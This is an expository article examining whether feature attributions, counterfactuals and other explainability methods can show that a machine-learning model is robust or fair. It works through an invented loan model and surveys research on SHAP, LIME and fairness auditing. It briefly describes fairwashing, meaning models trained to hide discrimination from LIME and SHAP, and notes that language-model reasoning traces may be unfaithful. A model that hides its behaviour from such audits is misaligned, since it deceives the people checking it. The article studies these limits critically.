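# Does explaining a model show that it is robust and fair?

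## What explainability, robustness and fairness mean

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to help people understand why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Such a model is a program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from data, rather than having a programmer write it. In a deep neural network, or a forest of several hundred decision trees, that rule is usually too complex for a person to follow, so people call these models black boxes. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers still use them to help decide who gets a loan, bail, extra medical care or a job interview. Kim and Doshi-Velez report in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* that some scoring systems for loan approval, disease severity, hiring and face recognition have shown gender and racial bias.

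People often take explanations as reassurance about such models. For example, a lender's adverse action notice explains to a consumer why a credit decision went against them, and regulations justify the notice as a way to prevent discrimination, according to *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022). The reasoning moves from one property of a model, that people can understand its decisions, to another, that it treats groups of people fairly. Many researchers extend the same reasoning to robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change.

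### The three properties

The international specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability as a property of an AI system that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. The audience matters because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a loan applicant.

Usage elsewhere is less settled. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, separates explainability (how a system reached a decision) from interpretability (why it did so, and what the output means to the user). According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), papers with one of these words in the title are sometimes about the other, and reviews of the field fail to distinguish explaining a black box from designing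 an interpretable model. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its computation, as with a short scorecard. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, and nothing guarantees that it matches how the model works. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does.

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs contain small errors, someone attacks it, or it is used on a different population from the one in its training data. NIST takes a similar definition from an international standard, under which a system is robust if it maintains its performance as circumstances vary. Testing for robustness therefore requires choosing a measure of performance, such as the share of a lender's loans that borrowers repay, and a range of circumstances. A lending model may perform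 well when application forms contain typing errors but badly in a recession.

Fairness has the most competing definitions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sort them into three families. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. Causal fairness asks whether a protected attribute, such as sex or race, influences the decision through a path that ought to be closed. Group fairness requires that some statistic of a model's decisions or errors be about equal across groups, and it is the notion that auditors can most readily compute. Its simplest version is statistical parity, which for a lender means equal approval rates:

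P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Datta and colleagues count more than 21 technical definitions of fairness and note that the main ones cannot all hold at once unless the model is perfect or trivial. Calling a model fair therefore means very little until someone names the measure. Even a good result on one measure doesn't show that a system is fair overall, since NIST observes that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

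### A loan model and a proxy

An invented example makes these definitions concrete. A lender scores each applicant with the formula

score = 0.2 + 0.4H + 0.3P

where H is 1 for an applicant with a high income and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 for an applicant with a favoured postcode and 0 otherwise. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. Applicants belong to group A or group B, and the group is not an input. Half of each group has a high income, whatever the postcode. The groups differ only in where they live: 80% of group A and 20% of group B have a favoured postcode. Four types of applicant are possible.

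| Income | Postcode | Score | Decision | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Favoured | 0.9 | Approve | 40% | 10% |
| High | Other | 0.6 | Approve | 10% | 40% |
| Low | Favoured | 0.5 | Approve | 40% | 10% |
| Low | Other | 0.2 | Refuse | 10% | 40% |

The lender approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. It approves every applicant with a high income, so the whole gap arises among applicants with low incomes, where it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

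Postcode works here as a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. If the two groups are of equal size, four out of five people with a favoured postcode belong to group A, so a rule that rewards the postcode mostly rewards group A. Deleting the protected attribute from the data doesn't change this. Datta and colleagues report that withholding demographic data from US mortgage lenders, though meant as a protection, in practice supports discrimination. Text can also contain proxies. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (Baker and Xiang, 2023) cites evidence that hiring software can discriminate against minority groups through patterns in their language, even after characteristics such as gender and ethnicity have been removed from the résumé.

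### Kinds of explanation

The loan model is interpretable, so it serves as its own explanation. It has two yes-or-no inputs and three numbers, and anyone can work through it by hand. Linear models, decision trees and rule lists are also interpretable because people can inspect their parameters directly, according to the taxonomy of methods in *Position* (2026). But Baker and Xiang point out that even a linear regression becomes hard to interpret as variables are added, and the same is true of decision trees when many are combined in an ensemble.

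Feature attribution is the most common tool for models that nobody can read in this way. It gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. SHAP divides the output among the features using Shapley values, a formula from cooperative game theory. For images, such methods usually produce a heatmap of the regions that contributed most.

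A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the decision to change. In the loan model, a refused applicant has a score of 0.2. A high income would raise it to 0.6 and a favoured postcode would raise it to 0.5, so either would be enough to change the decision. People who receive decisions may find this kind of explanation easier to use, partly because it describes changes to their circumstances rather than the model's weights.

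*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats concept-based explanations as the natural contrast to attribution, because they replace raw input features with named human concepts. For example, a model that reads bank statements has thousands of inputs that mean little individually, and a concept-based method would try to explain its decisions in terms such as "steady income" or "frequent overdrafts".

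Explanations by training example identify the past cases that most influenced a given prediction, which for a lender would be particular old loans. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), these explanations don't show which aspects of the influential examples mattered, while feature attribution doesn't show where in the training data the model learned its decisive features.

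Language models allow another kind of explanation, because a user can ask for the reasons behind an answer or read the chain of reasoning that precedes it. These reasons are easy to understand, but they are outputs of the model and may not describe the computation behind the answer. *Vision* (2026) reports that multiple studies have found that reasoning traces are not necessarily faithful. It recommends changing the factors that the explanation names and checking whether the decision changes.

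Internal analysis examines a model's inner workings instead of relying on its outputs. Its most active branch is mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers may try to identify the patterns of activity that represent a concept, or trace the chain of components that produces a particular answer. This requires access to the model's internals, whereas LIME needs only inputs and outputs.

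These methods also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation concerns the model's general behaviour. LIME is local, since its linear approximation holds only near one input. Permutation importance is global, since it shuffles one feature's values across the whole dataset and measures how much performance drops. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need local explanations to justify a particular decision, such as the rejection of a loan, and global ones to detect bias. For example, every applicant the loan model refuses has a low income, an unfavoured postcode and a score of 0.2, so a correct local explanation of a refusal is identical in both groups and does not show that refusal is four times as common in group B.

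One more distinction causes trouble because a single word covers both sides of it. Researchers also speak of robust explanations, and they do not mean robust models. In *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), an explanation is robust when several different methods with the same goal give consistent results. Others use the word for an explanation that hardly changes when the input changes slightly. Both are forms of stability in the explanation, and a model can lack robustness while its explanation has plenty. Suppose the lender refits the loan model and the weight on postcode moves from 0.30 to 0.29. Any account of how much income and postcode matter stays almost the same. Yet people with a low income and a favoured postcode now score 0.49, and the lender refuses all of them, which is 40% of group A and 10% of group B. (Both approval rates fall to 50%, so the gap closes by accident.)

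Baker and Xiang conflate explainability and robustness in their review. In an experiment they describe, researchers added noise to images and used several heatmap methods to explain an image classifier's predictions. As the noise grew, heatmaps from the SIDU method stayed consistent, while those from the older Grad-CAM deteriorated quickly. Baker and Xiang conclude that explanations can show whether a model is robust against noise. But the experiment compared explanation methods, so the steadier heatmaps are evidence about SIDU. Whether the classifier kept giving correct answers has to be measured separately.

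### The claim and its three readings

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations can be used to check other properties of a machine-learning system. People want more than accuracy from these systems, including safety and non-discrimination, but such goals often cannot be fully specified. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car ought to pass, or every confounding factor that might make a credit score discriminatory, so a tester who works from a list covers only the cases that someone thought of. A person who can follow the system's reasons can judge whether they are sound, including in situations that nobody listed.

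Doshi-Velez and Kim base their argument on incompleteness, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it formally. Incompleteness is a gap in the statement of the problem, and it leaves a bias that nobody has measured. Explanation is one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. Some systems therefore need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and validated the problem well enough in real use. Aircraft collision avoidance and postal code sorting are among their examples. They also remark that once researchers had formalised fairness and privacy, rigorous work on both went ahead without interpretability.

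Baker and Xiang go much further, concluding from their literature review that explainable AI can "ensure" fairness and robustness, along with privacy, security and transparency, and that responsible AI could not exist without it. In their main example for fairness, SHAP or LIME shows that gender contributed most to the refusal of a home loan, so developers have found a clear bias and must correct it. For robustness they cite, among other work, a score that compares models by how much an input must change, on average, before the decision changes. NIST gives some support to the claim that explanation is necessary, since it holds that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is fair or secure. But it does not accept that explanation is sufficient, because it adds that a transparent system is not necessarily fair or secure.

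Much of the disagreement comes from people interpreting the claim differently. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) raised an early version of this problem by asking whether the "trust" that explanations should create is faith in a model's performance, its robustness or something else. For fairness and robustness, the claim has at least three readings.

Taken literally, "ensure" means that an explanation proves the model cannot be unfair, or cannot fail under the stated conditions. Popoola and Sheppard reject this for post hoc methods, which they consider structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. The loan model is a counterexample that doesn't depend on post hoc methods. Its formula is a complete and faithful explanation and contains no protected attribute, yet the approval rates are 90% and 60%.

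A more modest reading treats an explanation as evidence that should raise or lower confidence without settling the question. A reassuring explanation is then evidence of fairness only if a fair model is more likely to produce it than an unfair one. This condition is hardest to meet when the party that explains has an interest in the result. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that explanations can be intentionally misleading when the explainer and the recipient have different interests. Datta and colleagues describe fairwashing, the use of explanations to make a discriminatory model appear fair, and cite work in which researchers trained a model to hide its discrimination from LIME and SHAP. An internal team with no reason to deceive itself is in a better position, though proxies can mislead it too.

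The third possibility is that explanations help people find failures. ISO/IEC describes them as helping developers locate bugs more easily and users uncover possible sources of bias. Most of the wording in Doshi-Velez and Kim also fits this view, such as the statement that interpretability can "assist in qualitatively ascertaining" whether a system is fair or robust. Finding a heavy weight on gender exposes a problem, but not finding one shows only that this search, with this method, did not turn anything up.

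The cases that Baker and Xiang collect under fairness mostly support this reading rather than the word "ensure". In one, researchers trained several models to predict which juvenile offenders would offend again. LIME showed that models with access to fixed characteristics such as sex and nationality relied largely on them, which pointed to the source of the problem. To learn whom the models harmed, the researchers had to compare error rates. The models were significantly more likely to wrongly label men and foreigners as future offenders.

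## What feature attributions measure and what they leave out

In the juvenile-offender study, LIME identified sex and nationality as inputs that some of the models relied on. The value of such a finding depends on what the attribution scores measure. LIME and SHAP measure different things, and people often misread both as showing what the model would do if an input were different.

### How LIME produces its numbers

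Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to alter an input through components that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the patches of similar pixels in an image. Each altered copy has some of these components switched off at random, and its weight in the linear fit shrinks with its distance from the original:

weight(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

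Here x is the original, z is the copy, D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. LIME then selects a limited number of components and fits its linear model to the weighted results.

In the loan model, the analyst's choice of σ can change the explanation of a refusal. An applicant with a low income and an unfavoured postcode (H = 0 and P = 0) has a score of 0.2 and is refused. The score is exactly linear, so fitting it on H and P returns the true weights of 0.4 and 0.3 for any σ. The decision is not linear, because either input alone is enough for approval and having both adds nothing. If all four types of applicant count equally, a linear fit to the decision gives income and postcode coefficients of 0.5 each. As σ shrinks, the type that differs from this applicant on both inputs counts for less, and both coefficients rise towards 1. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*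 (2019) warns that LIME explanations involve several such sources of uncertainty.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged limits of their method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the linear fit matches the model on the altered copies of the input and showing the result to the user.

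LIME also exposed a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the held-out test posts, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The test posts shared this quirk, so the problem did not show up in the accuracy figure, but a person reading the explanation could see that the classifier would fail elsewhere.

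### How SHAP produces its numbers

The total that SHAP divides among the features is the gap between the model's output for one input and its average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, compute each share with the Shapley formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The attribution is therefore the average change in the expected output when feature i becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known.

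With groups of equal size, half of the lender's applicants have a high income, half have a favoured postcode, and the average score is 0.55. The formula uses four values for the applicant with H = 0 and P = 0.

| Inputs known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Income only | 0.35 |
| Postcode only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.20 |

Adding income first lowers the expected score from 0.55 to 0.35. Adding it after postcode lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.20. Both changes are −0.20, so the attribution for income is −0.20. Adding postcode lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.40 or from 0.35 to 0.20, so its attribution is −0.15. The two attributions sum to −0.35, the total change from 0.55 to 0.20.

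For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut is to multiply each weight by the applicant's value minus the average value. For income this is 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.20. Other models require more computation, since 20 features already produce over a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, their general estimation method, runs a LIME-style regression on a sample of subsets, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

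Lundberg and Lee argued that this formula gives the only additive attribution with three desirable properties. The attributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature receives zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model raises that feature's contribution or leaves it the same. These are good rules for dividing a total, but they don't determine what the total means to an applicant. The −0.35 is the distance from the average score, whereas the applicant needs 0.30 more to reach the threshold. Postcode's attribution is −0.15, but a favoured postcode would add 0.30 and reverse the decision.

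### Why a zero attribution does not imply insensitivity

Suppose another lender scores people on income alone, and incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 thousand. The score is income in thousands divided by 100, capped at 0.6, which makes the average score 0.42. An applicant with an income of 42 thousand also scores 0.42, so SHAP gives income an attribution of zero, even though a rise to 50 thousand would lift the score to 0.50. If a competitor gives everyone 0.42 regardless of income, the attribution is also zero, so this applicant's attribution can't show which lender produced the score.

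Conversely, if the first lender removes the cap, nothing changes for people with incomes near 42, but the average score rises to 0.50 and the attribution becomes −0.08.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this weakness extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which is a reference set of inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one.

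Bilodeau and colleagues framed the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its current value. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays the same, and the alternative that it changes by at least some amount. The user sees only the attribution and applies any decision rule at all. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each in the worst case over all the models in question. The theorem states that

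specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1. No rule based on the attribution does better than such guesses.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes at least one training example outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second assumption. The theorem does not cover the two-input loan model, because its inputs take only two values and its form is fixed.

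The proof works like the example of the two lenders. Bilodeau and colleagues take two models that behave differently near the input and adjust each one far from the input until their averages produce the same attribution. They cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure, an inference that is invalid in general.

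Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on trained models. They used eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For each they trained ten neural networks and drew 20 test examples. They then used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, they ran the model on 20 copies of each example with the feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the model's slope near the input, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

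Every method, however, recovers the behaviour of a linear model. For example, dividing the loan applicant's attribution for income, −0.20, by −0.5 gives the true weight, 0.4. The gradient is also reliable for small enough changes in the input, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still mislead because they depend on the baseline.

In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, by changing the feature and recording the output. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, then n random queries within a distance δ detect a change of size ε with sensitivity 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ and no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of about 92% for a single feature. For ten features that vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, and this number grows exponentially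 with the number of features.

The experiments count against the way people use SHAP, but they don't show that it miscalculates anything. Direct queries were bound to do well at these tasks because they supplied the correct answers, and SHAP was built to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs, not to predict the effect of changing an input. An auditor who sees a near-zero attribution for a suspect input and concludes that the model ignores it is making the inference that the theorem rules out.

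### Suppressor variables

Attributions can also highlight features unrelated to the outcome the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A model must estimate a quantity Y from two inputs. X₂ is a disturbance unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best prediction is X₁ + X₂, with a weight of 1 on each, because adding X₂ cancels the disturbance in X₁.

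Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. Statisticians call age a suppressor variable in this case. A doctor who sees a high attribution for age could wrongly conclude that older people have a higher risk of the disease.

Haufe and colleagues argue that most uses of feature attribution assume that any feature given significant importance is statistically related to the target. They call this the statistical association property and argue that the methods lack it. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly when the data included suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions without being statistically related to the target themselves.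 *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) then derived exact expressions for common methods on a two-feature problem. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, both main versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations among the affected methods. Interpretable models have the same problem, because the weight on a suppressor variable is as easy to misread in a formula as in a chart.

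A high attribution for a protected attribute has two possible causes. A hiring model, for example, may be using sex to predict job performance or to remove an irrelevant difference from another input. Haufe and colleagues point out that you can't tell which from the attribution alone.

Whether the attribution is wrong depends on what it is supposed to describe. The model in the example computes X₁ + X₂, so an attribution to X₂ describes the formula correctly but is false as a statement about Y. It may even be useful for assessing robustness, since the predictions would go wrong if the source of X₂ failed. Common tests of explanations don't settle whether the attribution is wrong, because removing X₂ makes the model less accurate, which makes the attribution look correct.

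### Correlated features and unstable rankings

Suppressors are an extreme result of correlation between inputs. Cickovic and Serafino tested a more ordinary case in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which Cickovic and Serafino consider typical of credit-risk and economic data. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

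The researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They then applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. For the top ten features, they compared each method's ranking with the ranking implied by the weights used to generate the data, using a coefficient that equals 1 when two rankings match. They ran the procedure 500 times. With independent features, agreement was close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

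This experiment tests whether the rankings match the process that generated the data, not whether they are faithful to the fitted model. When two inputs carry similar information, a random forest may rely heavily on the one with the smaller true weight. An attribution that reflects this is correct about the forest but scores badly in the simulation. The results are therefore strong evidence against using attributions to learn what drives loan defaults, and weaker evidence against using them to learn what a particular model does. For the linear regression, one could also compare the attributions with the fitted coefficients to separate the two questions.

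Feature attributions can also change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, describes a case in which 20 models differ only in the random seed used in training. SHAP reports income as the top driver in roughly half of them and the ratio of debt to income in the other half. The top feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. The preprint includes a proof that, when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking taken from a single model can satisfy three requirements at once, among them faithfulness and stability. It does not attribute the problem to an error in SHAP, which computes each model's Shapley values correctly. But a lender that tells a regulator "income is our main factor" may be describing one training run, and the next scheduled update could make the statement false.

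### The disagreement problem

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 of them (84%) had often run into such disagreements. The interviewees cared mainly about whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another.

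Krishna and colleagues developed measures based on these concerns. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. They applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple individuals. On the news sentences, fewer than 10% of the top features usually had the same rank in two explanations. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and another gradient method over individual pixels was 0.001.

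Some attribution methods disagree only because they measure different things. For the refused loan applicant, a LIME fit on H and P gives income a weight of +0.4, and SHAP gives it −0.20. Both numbers are right. LIME's is positive because a higher income would raise the score, and SHAP's is negative because this applicant's low income pulls the score below the average. Almost all the data scientists knew that the raw values were not comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree about which features mattered most. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted that they didn't know how to choose.

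*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and treating explanations as signals to use alongside other validation. Agreement makes the output easier to act on, but *How can we trust opaque systems?* points out that several methods may agree and all be wrong, and therefore requires each method to give consistent results by itself first. However, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can all consistently give importance to the same irrelevant feature when it is a suppressor variable.

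### What defenders of attribution propose

One group of replies changes the calculation. The table of expected scores for the loan applicant did not specify how the unknown features should vary. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, in which the unknown features take values that are realistic given the known ones. These expectations are difficult to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which produces the commonly used marginal version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the right one because a model's inputs cause its output regardless of how they are related in the outside world. The effect of one input should therefore be measured while the others keep their usual distribution. They also show that the conditional version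 can credit a feature that the model never uses.

The same thing happens if the lender's data include each applicant's group but the formula still ignores it. For an applicant from group B with a low income and an unfavoured postcode, marginal SHAP gives group an attribution of zero. Conditional SHAP gives it −0.045 and changes postcode's attribution from −0.15 to −0.105, because learning that someone belongs to group B makes a favoured postcode less likely. The zero reflects the fact that the formula doesn't use group, and the −0.045 reflects postcode's role as a proxy for group, so an auditor has to decide which of these facts the audit is about.

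*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's total effect on the prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. If group membership influences where people live, it would then have an indirect effect through postcode and no direct one. Cickovic and Serafino note that causal Shapley values require a well-specified diagram of causes, which most projects lack, while conditional Shapley values require an estimate of how all the features vary together. They consider both methods too demanding and fragile for routine use with many features. The conditional method also gives importance to suppressors.

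Cickovic and Serafino suggest a simpler change, reporting attributions for groups of related features, such as socioeconomic status or credit behaviour. In the loan example, postcode and group together receive −0.15 under either version of SHAP, so there is no longer a dispute over how to split the credit. But the combined figure doesn't show the lender which of the two features the formula uses, and Cickovic and Serafino admit that with many correlated variables, even defining the groups can become a research task.

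Bilodeau and colleagues and Haufe and colleagues both conclude that the user should state the question precisely before choosing a method. Haufe and colleagues contrast a regulator who asks whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions with a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, and argue that no single explanation can serve both. For questions about how a feature relates to the target, they recommend the Pattern approach, which relates a fitted linear model to each feature separately. It correctly gives the suppressor in their examples no importance, and later versions extend it to non-linear models.

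Developers often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found that a model can depend on a feature even when this average is exactly zero. Marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that never occur together in the data, and the outputs there can cancel a real dependence. (The researchers who hid a model's discrimination from LIME and SHAP exploited the same weakness.) If each column of the data is shuffled independently before the values are computed, a small average does guarantee that the model can do without the feature, even when Kernel SHAP approximates the exact values poorly. This guarantee doesn't extend to individual people. For the lender with the capped income score, the average is about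 0.18, but the applicant with an income of 42 still gets a value of exactly zero.

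## Whether explanations can show that a model is fair

Group fairness compares decisions across groups of people, whereas a feature attribution divides the model's output for one person among the input features. In the loan model, even when group membership is added to the lender's data, marginal SHAP correctly gives it an attribution of zero for every applicant, yet the lender approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B.

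A lender that cited a characteristic's zero attribution as evidence of fairness would be relying on "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model can't discriminate by a characteristic it doesn't use. *Beyond XAI* (2023), a review of obstacles to responsible AI, reports the objection that looking for bias with feature attributions resembles this approach. It adds that most studies that use explanations to look for bias in language-processing systems use attributions.

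### Dividing a measured gap among the inputs

Attribution becomes more useful when its target is the gap between the groups instead of one person's score. The average score is 0.64 in group A and 0.46 in group B, a difference of 0.18. In a linear model, a feature's share of that difference is its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages:

income: 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0

postcode: 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18

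Postcode accounts for the whole gap, including the gap in decisions. If SHAP explains the approval itself (1 for yes, 0 for no), the average attribution for postcode is 0.15 in group A and −0.15 in group B, while income averages zero in both. The difference of 0.30 equals the 30-percentage-point gap between the approval rates.

*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) extends this idea to nonlinear models by changing the quantity that the Shapley formula divides among the features. The new quantity is the model's output, counted positively for people in one group and negatively for people in the other. The sign depends on the person's true group, even when the calculation replaces the group recorded in their data. Averaged over everyone, the attributions add up to the difference in statistical parity, and each feature's average is its contribution to that difference. Attributions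 for individuals matter less here, because parity is a property of whole groups.

The total is the parity difference of a model that makes each decision at random, with the score as the probability. For the loan model, it would be 0.18. The real lender uses a threshold, and its parity difference is 0.30, so an auditor has to check which of the two differences a chart divides up.

Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, pursued the same aim in a 2020 workshop paper. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, he wanted to find the inputs that "may be driving any observed fairness disparities". Someone has to record each applicant's group, choose a fairness measure and compute the gap before it can be divided among the inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also proposes the Equal Treatment Inspector, which looks for unequal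 treatment in the distribution of Shapley values and identifies the features responsible. In the loan model, postcode's attribution to the score is +0.15 for 80% of group A but only 20% of group B, while income's attributions have the same distribution in both groups. This comparison also requires knowing each applicant's group.

Decomposition can reveal contributions that cancel in the overall gap. Suppose the lender adds 0.3 to the score of anyone who has lived at the same address for five years, and that 20% of group A and 80% of group B have done so. The new input contributes 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.18, which brings the gap in average scores to zero. The decomposition still shows two large contributions of opposite sign, and a change to either input would make the average scores differ again.

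The attribution identifies postcode as the input behind the gap in approval rates, but it doesn't show whether the gap is unjust. Dropping postcode would equalise the rates. Whether the lender should drop it depends on how well postcode predicts repayment, what the law allows, and which measure of fairness applies.

### What the tools offer

Many institutions believe that explanation serves fairness. *Beyond XAI* cites a survey of published AI principles in which 26 of the 28 that address explainability also discuss fairness. Baker and Xiang describe systems that go beyond attributions by explaining a model's fairness to developers and users, collecting their feedback and revising the model. Others are more doubtful, including Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, who wrote *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, which *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*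 (2025) cites.

Early explanation tools were poorly equipped to show that a model is fair. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) listed features that would help a user detect bias and checked four tools against the list: LIME, IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit, the importance scores of a random forest, and the coefficients of a logistic regression (a weighted formula that produces a probability). All four could identify influential variables. None let users examine how an attribute they had marked as sensitive affects the model's performance, and only IBM's toolkit met the criterion on equal accuracy.

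Alikhademi and colleagues tried the tools on data from COMPAS, a commercial system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Researchers dispute whether COMPAS is fair. The coefficients gave some warning of a problem, because they showed that being under 25 and being African American pushed a defendant most strongly towards the "High Risk" label. But a user reading the same explanation could easily have missed proxies or unbalanced data. The checklist recorded only whether a tool had a feature, not how well the feature worked.

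The most direct test in lending is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, by the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab with Blattner and Spiess (2023). The team built a range of credit models and applied diagnostic tools from seven technology companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, and several open-source tools. It compared the results from different tools on the same question about the same model. A shorter paper from the project, with the same title, explains that lending is a useful setting because the models and the tools that describe them must satisfy existing anti-discrimination rules.

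FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* concludes that the tools it evaluates "hold promise" for managing explainability and fairness, and that guidance from regulators could encourage more consistent and responsible use. This supports giving lenders such tools to search for problems, but it does not establish that a tool's output can show a credit model to be fair. Consistency between tools would not establish that either.

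### How explanations change people's judgments

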